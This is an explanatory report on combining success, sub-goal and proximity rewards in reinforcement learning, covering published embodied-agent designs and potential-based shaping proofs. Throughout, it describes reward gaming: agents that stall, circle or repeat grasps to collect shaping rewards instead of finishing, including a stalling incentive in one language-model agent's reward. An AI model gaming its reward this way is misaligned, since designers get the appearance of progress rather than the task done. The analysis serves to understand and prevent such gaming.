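# Combining success, sub-goal and proximity rewards in reinforcement learning, and how agents exploit them

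## How success, sub-goal and proximity rewards work

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. A person usually writes the reward function, the rule that computes this number from what happened. For tasks that take many steps, designers often combine a success reward for finishing, sub-goal rewards for completing steps along the way, and a small, continual proximity reward for being close to the goal or moving towards it. The extra rewards can make a task learnable when it would otherwise be too hard, but the program can also end up getting more total reward by continuing to collect them than by finishing.

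### Agent, policy and return

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf. The program controlling the arm is the agent, and everything it acts on, including the arm's joints, is the environment. A state describes the situation at one moment: the joint angles, the cup's position, and whether the fingers are holding the cup. At each time step, the agent chooses an action, such as a small turn of one joint. The environment then moves to a new state, and the reward function assigns a number to what just happened. An episode is one attempt at the task, and it ends when the arm finishes or runs out of time.

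The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It may be partly random, in which case it assigns a probability to every available action. In many current systems the policy is a neural network, and learning changes the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

"More reward" has to mean more over the whole episode, since the arm may need to reach away from the shelf to fetch the cup. The quantity to maximise is therefore the return, the sum of all the rewards in the episode, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

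return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward on the first step, r₁ is the reward on the second, and γ sets how much rewards after the first step count, from not at all at γ = 0 to in full at γ = 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives the example of a task whose only reward is a 1 at the end. With γ = 0.99, reaching the end in 15 steps yields a return of 0.86 and reaching it in 17 steps yields 0.84, so the agent gets a higher return by finishing sooner. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) offers the rule of thumb that rewards more than about 1/(1 − γ) steps away, or about 100 steps for γ = 0.99, count for little.

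A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return, which is the return averaged over any randomness. Optimality is defined by the reward function as written, so the designer's intent matters only to the extent that the function captures it.

Setting a task this way is attractive because, as Roy points out, the designer has to be able to rate solutions but does not have to know one. For example, the designer does not need to work out which joint should turn when.

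### The trouble with paying only for success

The most obvious reward for the cup task is 1 when the cup stands on the shelf and 0 on every other step. This success reward is sparse, meaning that almost every step gives the same uninformative reward. It is easy to write and hard to misread, and researchers still use rewards of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) includes three simulated robot-arm tasks (picking up a cube, putting a can in a bin, fitting a square nut over a rod) in which the agent receives −1 on each step while the task is unfinished and 0 once it is complete. The penalty adds some pressure to finish quickly, but it doesn't show the agent whether a failed attempt came close, because all failed attempts of the same length get the same score.

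An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so it may almost never earn a reward that is given only for success. If a task needs ten correct choices in a row, with four actions available each time, random choice succeeds with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about once in a million tries. If the task needs twenty correct choices, it succeeds about once in a trillion. Every failure earns zero, so a robot arm that bumps a cup against the edge of a shelf scores the same as one that never moves toward the shelf, and training can't favor either attempt. These odds are only illustrative, since many different movements will put a cup on a shelf, but a real arm needs far more than ten steps and has far more than four movements to choose from.

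This is the exploration problem. The agent never receives the reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Once it does receive the reward, it faces a second problem, called credit assignment, which is working out which actions earned the reward. If the arm succeeds by luck after 150 actions, some of those actions mattered and most probably did not, but a single reward of 1 at the end does not distinguish them.

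*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) separates exploration from credit assignment using a standard test task, in which an agent must pick up a key, later use it to open a door, and collect a reward behind the door. The agent has to explore to get through the door for the first time, and then has to assign credit correctly to learn from that episode that picking up the key mattered. Most methods assume that actions closer in time to the reward had more influence on it, so they strengthen the last few steps and give little credit to picking up the key much earlier. The survey also cites several studies in which widely used algorithms struggled to learn from a few isolated successes and improved greatly when training replayed those successes more often. Finding the reward once is therefore not enough, but how often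 an agent must succeed before it learns is still an open question, according to the survey.

A reward can be late without being rare. In *Learning-Guided Sparsification of Dynamic Graphs in Robotic Exploration* (2026), a model prunes the graph that a robot uses to explore an unfamiliar space, and the reward depends mainly on how much of the space the robot has covered by the end. Every run covers some of the space, so the reward is not rare, but it comes so late that the model had trouble learning which pruning decisions had helped. Small intermediate rewards, based on the knowledge gained right after each decision, were critical for learning a value function (an estimate of the return still to come from a given state), although they did not remove the problem.

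*Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, by contrast, uses 300 successful runs for each of its robot-arm tasks, recorded by six human operators, so the learner starts with examples of success and does not have to find one by chance. When nobody can supply demonstrations, designers usually adjust the reward function instead.

### Three payments in one sum

A sub-goal bonus is a reward for completing an intermediate step, such as grasping the cup. If the agent gets a bonus after the fifth of the ten choices in the example above, random search finds it about once in a thousand tries (4⁵ = 1,024). Once the agent repeats those five choices reliably, finding the remaining five takes about another thousand tries. The two searches together take about two thousand tries, compared with about a million without the bonus. The bonus also arrives soon after the actions that earned it, which helps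 with credit assignment.

Sub-goal rewards require the designer to know something about how to do the task. If the designer guesses wrong about which steps are necessary, that error becomes part of the reward.

A proximity reward encourages the agent to be close to a goal, and it can give feedback on nearly every step. The measure of closeness may be physical distance or a similarity score. Murphy describes a version for goals written in words. One network turns the camera image into a vector, another turns the sentence describing the goal into a vector, and the reward is higher the more closely the two vectors point in the same direction.

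Put together, the payments form a weighted sum:

R = w₁·success + w₂·sub-goal + w₃·proximity

R is the reward on a single step, and the designer chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. *DSADF* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses this form to train an agent for Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2. Its proximity term is a similarity score between a text description of what the agent has just done and a text description of the sub-goal, and it is zero when the similarity is below a threshold.

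A sum of this kind is called a hierarchical reward. It differs from hierarchical reinforcement learning, which splits the policy itself into levels, and either can be used without the other. The broader term "shaping reward" covers anything a designer adds to the task's own reward to make learning easier. One family of shaping rewards, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policies unchanged, but a sub-goal bonus or proximity reward doesn't have this guarantee just because it seems sensible.

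The agent maximises the return, and a term's share of the return depends on how often its reward is given as well as on its weight, so the weights alone don't show which term matters most. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, success has the largest weight but is rewarded only once if the episode ends there, while a proximity reward can be given on every step and add up to more. Frequency also matters for sub-goals. A designer can reward a grasp once, each time the hand closes on the cup, or on every step while the hand holds it, and these create quite different incentives under the same weight.

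### Being near and getting nearer

Designers use distance in two ways that sound alike. One is to pay for where the agent is. *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* (2020) has a robot arm lift a block, and while the hand is still reaching for the block its reward on each step is

1 − tanh(10·d)

where d is the distance from the centre of the gripper to the centre of the block. The function tanh rises smoothly from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so the payment is near 1 at the block and fades with distance. With d in metres, it comes to about 0.90 at one centimetre, 0.24 at ten and 0.005 at thirty. The arm gets a clear signal close to the block and hardly any from across the table. The reward then rises to 1 when the arm has grasped the block and 2.25 when it has lifted it.

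The same work compares this with a reward it calls sparse, which gives 0 while reaching, 1 for touching the block, 1.25 for grasping it and 2.25 for lifting it. In this report's terms, that is a set of sub-goal bonuses without the proximity term. Much sparser rewards exist, and authors differ on how rare a reward must be to count as sparse.

The other way is to reward the change in distance since the last step. This is called a progress reward, and it is positive for approaching and negative for retreating. *Evolution Gym* (2022), a set of tasks for simulated soft robots, includes one in which the robot lifts a box out of a hole. On each step the robot receives 10 times the change in the box's height, so if the box sinks back, the robot loses the reward it got for raising it. A similar term for sideways movement subtracts reward when the box drifts from its target line and restores it when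 the box comes back.

Proximity and progress rewards both encourage the hand to approach the block, but they differ when it stands still. A hand that stops one centimetre from the block keeps receiving 0.90 per step under the proximity reward above, but receives nothing more under a progress reward. Proximity rewards therefore accumulate over time, while progress rewards, without discounting, add up over an episode to the starting distance minus the final distance, whatever route the hand took. This sum depends on the progress reward being negative when the hand moves away. Roy warns of agents that run in circles to be rewarded repeatedly for progress, which is a risk wherever approaching is rewarded and retreating is not penalised.

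### True reward, proxy reward and the cup

It is therefore useful to distinguish the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, from the proxy reward, which the agent trains on. In the cup example, the success reward alone is a fair statement of the true reward, and the proxy is the whole weighted sum. The success reward leaves things out, such as whether the arm breaks a plate on the way, but it is good enough for judging whether the arm did its job.

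Reward gaming, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, means scoring high on the proxy while doing badly on the true reward. The agent is doing what training selects for, so reward gaming requires no malfunction and a better learning algorithm does not cure it. Roy explains that designers fail to foresee it because they write a reward with certain situations in mind, and an agent exploring a large environment ends up in others, where the same reward encourages the wrong thing. The effects of repairs are also hard to predict, because rewards accumulate over time, discounting changes their relative size, and the components compete with one another. *FOCUS* (Grigorov, Darvish and Vijaykumar, 2026) still lists sensitivity to reward design among the limits on reinforcement learning for robots, along with its need for large amounts of data and the cost and danger of trial and error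 on real machines.

The arm and the cup make the competition between components concrete. The arm has 200 steps. The episode ends when the cup stands on the shelf, or after step 200 if it never gets there. The payments are these:

| Term | What earns it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Success reward | The cup stands on the shelf | 1, once |
| Sub-goal bonus | Grasping the cup | 0.5 |
| Sub-goal bonus | Lifting the cup | 0.5 |
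| Proximity reward | Closeness of the hand to the cup, then of the held cup to the shelf | Up to 0.2 on every step |

The agent receives each bonus once per episode unless otherwise noted. The weights are the ones Dou and colleagues chose for Crafter. The cup task is not from their work, and their proximity term compares texts and has a cut-off, so problems in the cup task don't prove that their agent has the same faults.

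Published rewards for robot arms combine the same parts in very different proportions. In *Motion Planner Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation in Obstructed Environments* (2020), an arm has to lift an object out of a box. The rewards per step are up to 0.1 for reaching towards the object, 0.35 for grasping it and up to 0.5 for lifting it. The agent receives only the largest of these three amounts, and success adds 150. The success reward is therefore 300 times the largest reward for any other step, compared with five times the largest proximity reward for the cup.

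Whether five times is enough depends on what else the arm could do in its 200 steps. If it puts the cup on the shelf, it receives the success reward and both bonuses, but the episode ends and it receives nothing more. If it holds its hand beside the cup instead, it keeps receiving reward until time runs out. The designer has to work out which policy has the higher return and, if it is the idle one, what to change so that finishing the task yields more.

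## Reward designs in published embodied agents

Designers have settled these questions in quite different ways, as four systems from 2024 and 2025 show. All four train embodied agents, which act through a body, though here the bodies and their surroundings are simulated. DSADF plays Crafter, ERA does household chores and moves a robot arm, EmboMatrix plans household chores, and ReLIC searches unfamiliar houses for small objects. All four add dense rewards, which give feedback before the agent finishes the task, but only ERA's designers tested each kind of dense reward on its own.

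### DSADF: sub-goals and proximity from text

Dou and colleagues' DSADF combines a small reinforcement learning agent, which chooses the moves in the game, with a vision-language model, which does the planning. A vision-language model is a large neural network that takes in images and text and produces text; DSADF uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. At the start of each training episode, the model breaks the task into short steps, generates a critique of the list and writes a corrected one. For the task "mine iron", the list has nine steps: find trees, chop trees, place a crafting table, make a wooden pickaxe, find stone, mine stone, make a stone pickaxe, find iron, mine iron. The first eight steps are the sub-goals, and the last is the task itself.

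The success term is a plain indicator, equal to 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The sub-goal term adds up the same kind of indicator over all the sub-goals. For the proximity term, SentenceBERT, a network that turns sentences into vectors, encodes the sub-goal and a description of what the agent's latest action changed, and the reward depends on the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

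proximity = cos(transition, sub-goal) if this exceeds β, and 0 otherwise

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The threshold β presumably keeps the agent from collecting small rewards for loosely related actions, since any two sentences about chopping and mining will be somewhat similar. Dou and colleagues do not give its value. A low β would reward almost any action, while a very high one would reward only actions that almost exactly match the sub-goal, so the term would work much like another sub-goal bonus.

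Dou and colleagues describe this term as encouraging the agent to stay near target objects or regions, but the formula doesn't include physical distance. It rewards actions whose descriptions resemble the sub-goal, which is often useful. However, an agent walking towards a distant tree may earn nothing for getting closer if the description of walking isn't similar enough to "chop tree".

Success has a weight of 1, each sub-goal 0.5 and proximity 0.2. Mining iron has eight sub-goals, so their rewards add up to 4, four times the success reward, even if the agent receives each one only once. It is unclear whether the agent can receive them more than once, because the published training procedure recomputes the sub-goal sum on every step and keeps no record of completed sub-goals. If a sub-goal's indicator equals 1 only at the moment of completion, the agent gets 0.5 then and perhaps again whenever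 it repeats the step, for example by chopping another tree. If the indicator stays at 1 afterwards, an agent that has completed all eight sub-goals collects 4 on every remaining step of a 10,000-step rollout. Either reading could give the agent a reason to delay finishing.

### What the Crafter results measure

Dou and colleagues compared DSADF with several other agents, including a sparse-reward agent trained only on the success reward. All of them started from the same pre-training, so the sparse-reward agent did not have to learn the game from scratch. On the second of four tasks, DSADF succeeded in 53 of 60 test runs (88.33%) and the sparse-reward agent in 43 (71.67%). This task is listed as crafting a stone sword in the main text but as mining iron in the appendix. DSADF was also faster, averaging 1,648 seconds against 2,979. On the other three tasks, its success rate was between 8 and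 10 percentage points higher than the sparse-reward agent's.

An agent with a curiosity reward, given for reaching states it has not seen before, did nearly as well as DSADF on the second task. It succeeded in 51 of 60 runs (85%) without sub-goals or a proximity reward. The difference of two runs is too small to show that DSADF is better. Most of the improvement over the sparse reward therefore did not require information about the steps of the task.

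DSADF also differs from the sparse-reward agent in more than its reward. During the test, its planner gives the agent one short step at a time, and a smaller vision-language model takes over the steps the agent performs poorly. When Dou and colleagues removed this smaller model, success on the second task fell to 81.67%, or 49 runs. That leaves six of the ten extra successes to be explained by the planner and the dense rewards together.

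Separating the planner's effect from that of the dense rewards would require an agent that has the planner but lacks the sub-goal bonus, the proximity reward or both. Dou and colleagues did not train one. Their experiment without the planner also removes the dense rewards, because the planner supplies the sub-goals, and its results are those of the sparse-reward agent. The appendix lists the tasks, actions and prompts but does not test the reward terms separately. The 88.33% result is therefore decent evidence that the whole system works, but weak evidence for its reward function.

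The same applies to Housekeep, a simulated home in which the agent moves misplaced objects to where they belong. DSADF placed 92% to 96% of objects correctly, compared with 71% to 79% for the sparse-reward agent. Here the designers gave DSADF no stated task, so the vision-language model had to infer one from a record of earlier actions and rewards. The success term therefore depended on the model's guess about the goal, as well as on the sub-goals it had inferred.

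### ERA: each sub-goal counts once

*ERA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains a vision-language model to act directly. On each turn, the model writes a description of what it sees, a reflection on what has happened so far, a plan and one action. In the household tasks, the action is a phrase such as "find an apple", which the simulator carries out. In the robot-arm tasks, it is seven numbers that give the gripper's position, its rotation and whether it is open.

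Training had two stages. The model first learned from recorded runs and other examples, and then practised in the simulator with reinforcement learning. The reward on each turn was the sum of a success reward, a sub-goal bonus and what Chen and colleagues call a behaviour-shaping reward:

| Term | Household tasks | Robot-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success | +4 | +3 |
| Sub-goal, first time only | +1 for each condition of the task | +1 for each target object the gripper approaches |
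| Behaviour | −0.5 for an action the simulator cannot carry out | +0.5 for describing more than 75% of the objects correctly, −0.5 for less than 25% |

The household sub-goals come from the simulator's formal definition of the task, not from a language model's guess. For "wash the apple and put it in the refrigerator", one condition is that the apple is clean, and an agent that washes it five times still receives a reward of 1. The robot arm earns its sub-goal bonus when the gripper first comes within a distance of 0.2 of a target object. Like a proximity reward, this bonus depends on distance, but hovering beside the object earns nothing more.

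Chen and colleagues also anticipated one exploit. A model could have avoided the penalty for bad descriptions by not writing any, so they subtract 0.5 for an unreadable or missing description too.

They advise making the success reward larger than anything an agent could accumulate from the other terms. The robot-arm reward does not do this. An episode lasts up to 15 turns, and a good description on every turn adds up to 7.5, compared with 3 for success. Leaving sub-goals aside, an agent that describes the scene well and finishes on the fifth turn gets 5.5, while one that describes it equally well and never finishes gets 7.5. The discount factor of 0.99 barely changes this. The formula therefore rewards stalling, although nothing in the results indicates that the trained agent stalled.

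### What each ERA term contributed

Chen and colleagues trained the model with different parts of the reward and tested it on kinds of tasks that they had kept out of training. The results show how often it succeeded:

| Reward during training | Household tasks | Robot-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 46% | 41.7% |
| Success and sub-goals | 49% | 42.8% |
| Success and behaviour | 47% | 41.7% |
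| All three | 60% | 43.8% |

Each column covers roughly a hundred tasks, so one percentage point is about one task. Adding sub-goals alone gained three household tasks and adding behaviour rewards alone gained one, which could easily be chance. Adding both gained 14. Chen and colleagues say this is because positive guidance and penalties complement each other. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible, since a bonus for washing the apple helps little if the agent wastes its turns on impossible actions.

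After the first stage, before reinforcement learning, the model already succeeded on 47% of the unseen household tasks and 32.3% of the unseen robot-arm tasks. Training with the success reward alone did not improve the household rate, which went from 47% to 46%, so the entire gain there came with the dense rewards. On the robot arm, the success reward alone accounted for 9.4 of the 11.5 points gained.

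Chen and colleagues suggest that task length explains the difference. An agent can finish the shortest robot-arm tasks in four or five steps, so a single reward at the end is close to the actions that earned it, whereas household episodes can run to 30 turns. Length is probably part of the answer, but the dense rewards also differ in content. Washing the apple completes part of the household task, while bringing the gripper near an object only prepares the agent to move it. A fair test of the length explanation would compare long and short versions of the same task.

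When Chen and colleagues skipped the first stage and applied reinforcement learning directly to the original model, it failed every task. Dense rewards could not help a model that lacked the basic skills. Changing the reward is also only one way to deal with credit assignment. Chen and colleagues tried another, in which the learner estimates one value for a whole turn instead of one for each fragment of text the model writes. This raised household success from 48% to 60%, almost as much as the dense rewards did, and robot-arm success from 35.4% to 43.8%, four times the gain from the dense rewards.

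### EmboMatrix: one reward for a whole plan

A language model that writes its entire plan in advance can't receive feedback after each action. Lei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *EmboMatrix*, trained models this way on household tasks. The model reads a description of the scene and writes a sequence of commands, such as moving to the chicken, picking it up and opening the microwave. The simulator carries out the sequence, and the model receives one reward for the whole plan:

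R = format + β·(relevant objects touched) + α·(goal conditions met)

The format term rewards a plan that follows the required layout. The next term counts the goal-relevant objects that the plan uses, and the last counts the goal conditions that hold when the plan ends. Here β is a weight, unrelated to DSADF's threshold.

Lei and colleagues describe this as a curriculum that leads the model from correct format to relevant objects to completed goals. The formula just adds the terms, and the stages come from the order in which a model can earn them. The simulator cannot run an unreadable plan, and a plan that involves none of the right objects cannot meet the goal.

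The counting rules limit the reward for repetition. The object term counts distinct objects, so picking up the same cup ten times earns no more than picking it up once. The goal term depends only on the final state, so a plan gets no credit for putting the cup on the shelf if it later takes it off. Completing everything earns no separate bonus. In one example, a plan by the language model DeepSeek-R1 puts a chicken wing in the microwave but never switches the microwave on, and it scores 0.5 out of 1. A plan can still earn the full object reward by handling the right objects, even if handling them achieves nothing.

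The object term matters because of the learning method, Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each task the learner draws a group of plans and gives each one an advantage, which determines whether training makes that plan more or less likely:

advantage = (the plan's reward − the group's mean) / the group's standard deviation

If every plan in the group fails and receives the same reward, each reward equals the group mean, so training does not favor any plan. The object term gives a failed plan that uses the chicken and the microwave a higher reward than a failed plan that uses neither.

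Lei and colleagues tested this by removing the object term. The goal reward rose quickly with the term and stayed low throughout training without it. They plotted the goal reward separately, which is the right comparison because the object term alone would have raised the total reward. However, the evidence is only two learning curves, and they did not test the format term this way.

Training raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 5.5% to 65.8% on the designers' own test tasks, and from 4.1% to 62.9% on an existing benchmark, Embodied Agent Interface. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 3.8% to 48.7% on the designers' tasks but only from 0.2% to 8.9% on the existing benchmark. These gains reflect the whole training system, including a large supply of automatically generated tasks, so they do not isolate the effect of the reward.

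### ReLIC: a reward for finding the way

Navigation lends itself to a simpler design, because the distance still to travel is a natural measure of progress. Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues (2024), in *ReLIC*, used a common form of it to train an agent that searches houses for objects such as a bowl or an apple. The agent sees through a camera, and it can move forward 25 centimetres, turn, tilt the camera or stop. On each step it receives

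R = (previous distance − current distance) − 0.001 + 2 for success

where distance is the length in metres of the shortest walkable path to the nearest object of the right kind. To succeed, the agent must choose to stop within two metres of such an object, with at least ten pixels of it in view. Any stop ends the episode, and so does reaching 500 steps.

An agent that starts ten metres from a bowl needs at least 32 forward moves to get within two metres of it, and earns 8 in progress rewards for doing so. Stopping there earns another 2, and the step penalties total a few hundredths. Most of the return therefore comes from progress, just as most of it can come from sub-goals in DSADF. Unlike in DSADF, the agent loses its progress rewards if it moves away again, so pacing back and forth for the full 500 steps loses it 0.5 in step penalties.

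The nearest object may change along the way, for example when the agent passes a doorway and a different bowl becomes closer. The total progress reward still depends only on the starting and final distances, as long as each distance in the formula is measured to the object that was nearest at that time.

Path distance also works better than straight-line distance when a wall separates the agent from the bowl. An agent rewarded for reducing straight-line distance will walk up to the wall and then have to lose reward to go around it, while a reward for reducing path distance leads it to the door. The simulator can calculate path distance from its map of the house, which the agent never sees. A robot in a real house would need a map or a substitute, such as a learned model that estimates progress from camera images.

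The agent can succeed by stopping two metres away, but it still earns progress rewards for coming closer. One more forward move earns about 0.25, while delaying the success reward by one step reduces the return by only 0.02 at Elawady and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99. The agent therefore gets a higher return by walking on until something blocks it. The extra steps are harmless when the target is a bowl on a table, but they show that even a well-behaved progress term can affect where the agent prefers to stop.

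Elawady and colleagues studied memory. Over 15 episodes in the same unfamiliar house, their agent's success rate rose from 23% to 43%, while the best of the other agents stayed at around 22%. All the agents had the same reward, so the result is not evidence for or against that reward.

### Task success and hidden gaming

Reports like these are good evidence of practice because they record formulas and weights that people have used. They can also show that one complete system performs better than another. All four score their agents on whether they accomplish the task. An agent that collected bonuses but never finished would lower the reported score, so a system with a high success rate cannot be exploiting its reward most of the time.

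Reward gaming could still account for some of the failures. DSADF failed in about 12% of test runs on its second task, and ERA failed on 40% of the unseen household tasks. A success rate does not distinguish an agent that got lost from one that lingered to collect rewards. Chen and colleagues sorted ERA's errors into mistakes of perception, reasoning and planning, but none of these categories covers an agent that perceives and plans well and stalls because stalling earns more reward. A researcher could look for such cases by comparing total reward with task success in each run and identifying failed runs with unusually high rewards.

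Published designs are also a selected sample. Chen and colleagues chose their reward values by trial and adjustment, and reported only the values they kept. If an earlier version taught the agent to stall, the final success rates would not show it.

The designs differ in the details that determine whether an agent can collect rewards indefinitely, and for DSADF some of those details are missing:

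| Choice | Dou and colleagues: DSADF | Chen and colleagues: ERA | Lei and colleagues: EmboMatrix | Elawady and colleagues: ReLIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-goal rewards: once or repeatedly | Unclear | Once per episode | Once per plan | No sub-goals |
| Closeness: for a state or a change | For any action whose description resembles the sub-goal | For first reaching a state near the object (robot arm only) | No closeness reward | For the change in distance, positive or negative |
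| Measure of distance | Cosine between two texts | Straight line from gripper to object | None | Shortest walkable path |
| Weights | Success 1, each sub-goal 0.5, proximity 0.2 | Success 4 or 3, each sub-goal 1, behaviour up to 0.5 either way | α per goal condition, β per relevant object, plus format | Success 2, progress 1 per metre, −0.001 per step |
| What ends the episode | In tests, success or 15,000 steps; in training, not stated | Success, or 30 turns (household) or 15 turns (robot arm) | The end of the plan | The stop action, or 500 steps |

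## Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

An agent with ReLIC's progress reward loses what it gained if it walks away from the bowl, while an agent with DSADF's sub-goal bonuses may be able to earn the same bonus twice. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves a theorem about this difference. A designer can add rewards of one particular form to any task without changing which policies are best, but any other form will change them in some environments.

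### The theorem and its proof

The designer first chooses a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number for how promising it is. On each step the agent then receives, on top of the task's own reward, a shaping reward of

F = γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

In potential-based shaping, the potential Φ works like height on a hillside. The agent gains reward by climbing and loses it by descending, and a walk that ends where it began gains no height. According to the theorem, for any Φ, even a misleading one, a policy is optimal with the shaping reward if and only if it is optimal without it.

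One way to prove it is to add up the shaping rewards along a path. Let Φ₀ be the potential of the first state, Φ₁ the potential of the second, and so on. The discounted total is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ₁ and the second takes it away. The second contributes γ²Φ₂ and the third takes that away. Every potential in the middle of the path cancels like this, so after N steps only two terms remain:

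total shaping = γᴺ·Φ_N − Φ₀

If the episode never ends and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to 0. If the episode ends, the designer can remove the first term by setting the potential to 0 at the end. Either way the total is −Φ₀, which the agent can't change because it doesn't control where it starts. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, gives another proof. It uses Q-values, where Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

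Q*(s, a) = average of [ R + γ·max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here R is the task's reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next action a′, and the average is over the states that the action might lead to. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = average of [ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

This is the Bellman equation for a task whose reward is R + F, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. The equation has only one solution, so the optimal Q-values of the shaped task are the old ones minus Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, so subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

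The same shift applies to the Q-values of every policy, not just the optimal ones. As Klassen points out, near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal. This matters because training rarely finds an exact optimum.

### What "necessary" means

Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential-based form is necessary, apart from harmless changes such as multiplying all rewards by a positive number. This means that for any other bonus, someone could construct an environment in which it changes the best policy, although the bonus may do no damage in a particular task.

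Suppose a designer gives the agent a reward of 0.5 each time the robot hand closes on the cup and no penalty when it opens. By closing and opening the hand, the agent returns to its earlier state and gains 0.5, which no potential function can produce. The bonus may do no harm if the hand locks shut after the first grasp, but if the hand can open again and the task's own reward is small enough, repeated grasping becomes the best policy. A bicycle-riding agent learned to circle instead of reaching its goal under the same kind of reward, with a bonus for approaching the goal and no penalty for moving away.

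A designer who knows the environment can therefore use a wider range of bonuses. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives the example of a bonus whose expected value is the same for every action in every state. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that any non-trivial environment has bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged but are not potential-based. For instance, a small bonus for an action that is already the only best choice need not change the best policy. Unlike potential-based shaping, this requires the designer to know which action is best or estimate it during training.

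### Potentials for distance and for flags

Any potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but some are more useful than others. The ideal choice is the optimal value function V*, the expected return from each state under the best policy. With Φ = V*, the best action in every state has an expected value of zero in the shaped task and every worse action has a negative value, so the agent hardly needs to look ahead. Knowing V* would make training unnecessary, but a designer may have a rough estimate of it to use as the potential.

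Ng and colleagues tried this on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The agent tries to move north, south, east or west. The move works with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent goes in a random direction. Each step costs 1, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). A random slip gains nothing on average, so each attempt to approach the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress, and the expected number of steps is roughly the distance divided by 0.8. This suggests the potential

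Φ = −(grid distance to the goal)/0.8

where grid distance counts squares horizontally plus vertically. On a 10-by-10 grid, for example, the start is 18 squares from the goal and has a potential of −22.5. One square closer, the potential is −21.25, so the shaping reward for that move is 1.25. An attempt to approach earns an average of 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 in shaping, which cancels the step cost, while an attempt to retreat costs 2 on average. The agent can tell the two apart after a few steps instead of having to reach the goal first.

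In a second task, the agent has to collect four numbered flags in order and then go to the goal. The state has to include which flags it has already collected, since the same square can be a good place to be before flag 3 and a bad one afterwards. The potential is

Φ = −((5 − n − 0.5)/5)·t

where n is the number of flags collected and t is the estimated number of steps to the goal. The trip has five legs, and the 0.5 treats the agent as halfway through the current one. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises to −28, −20, −12 and −4 as the agent collects the flags. Each flag therefore earns a shaping reward of 8, and reaching the goal, where the potential is 0, earns the last 4. This is a sub-goal bonus in potential-based form, and it doesn't require the designer to know where the flags are.

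The experiments compared agents without shaping to agents with these potentials, with half the distance potential, and with a more finely tuned potential for the flags. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024), shaping made the agent faster at learning to visit the series of goals. Both tasks are small, and the designers could estimate V* quite well in both, so the experiments show the effect of a good potential more than that of a typical one.

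### The cup rewards as one potential

The sub-goal and proximity rewards for the cup fit into a single potential with the same weights. Let Φ be 0.5 if the hand is holding the cup, plus another 0.5 if the held cup is off the table, plus 0.2 times a closeness score from 0 to 1. The score measures how close the hand is to the cup until the arm grasps it, and how close the cup is to the shelf while the arm holds it. With γ = 1, a successful attempt goes like this:

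| Situation | Φ | Shaping reward for getting there |
|---|---|---|
| Hand far from the cup | 0 | None |
| Hand beside the cup | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Cup in hand on the table, far from the shelf | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Cup lifted, still far from the shelf | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| Lifted cup beside the shelf | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| Episode over | 0 | −1.2 |

Grasping the cup earns 0.3 instead of 0.5, because the closeness score drops from 1 to 0 when it switches from the hand to the shelf. Letting go loses the same 0.3, so a hundred rounds of grasping and releasing add up to zero, whereas a plain bonus of 0.5 for every grasp would add up to 50. Holding the hand still beside the cup also earns nothing, compared with 0.2 per step under the original proximity reward.

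When the episode ends, the agent loses all the shaping reward it has collected. If time runs out while it is holding the cup beside the shelf, it loses 1.2 on the last step and finishes with a total of 0. If it puts the cup on the shelf, it loses the same 1.2 but receives the success reward of 1, so its total is 1. Every episode therefore has the same total as it would with the success reward alone, and the shaping rewards change only the timing of the agent's feedback.

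ERA's one-time bonuses help keep the best policy unchanged, but an agent that washes the apple and never puts it in the refrigerator still keeps its reward of 1.

Recent robot systems use potentials much like the one for the cup. *AtomicRL* (2026) divides a long task into short ones, and its potential combines the number of the current short task with an estimate of progress within it. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) uses the running total of bonuses for milestones reached as one potential and has a second potential for local progress.

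### What the potential must be when an episode ends

Designers can easily forget to set Φ to 0 at the end of an episode, because their formula usually gives a value for every state and nothing in the code overrides it. If Φ_N isn't 0, the term γᴺ·Φ_N stays in the return, and the agent can influence it by choosing where the episode ends.

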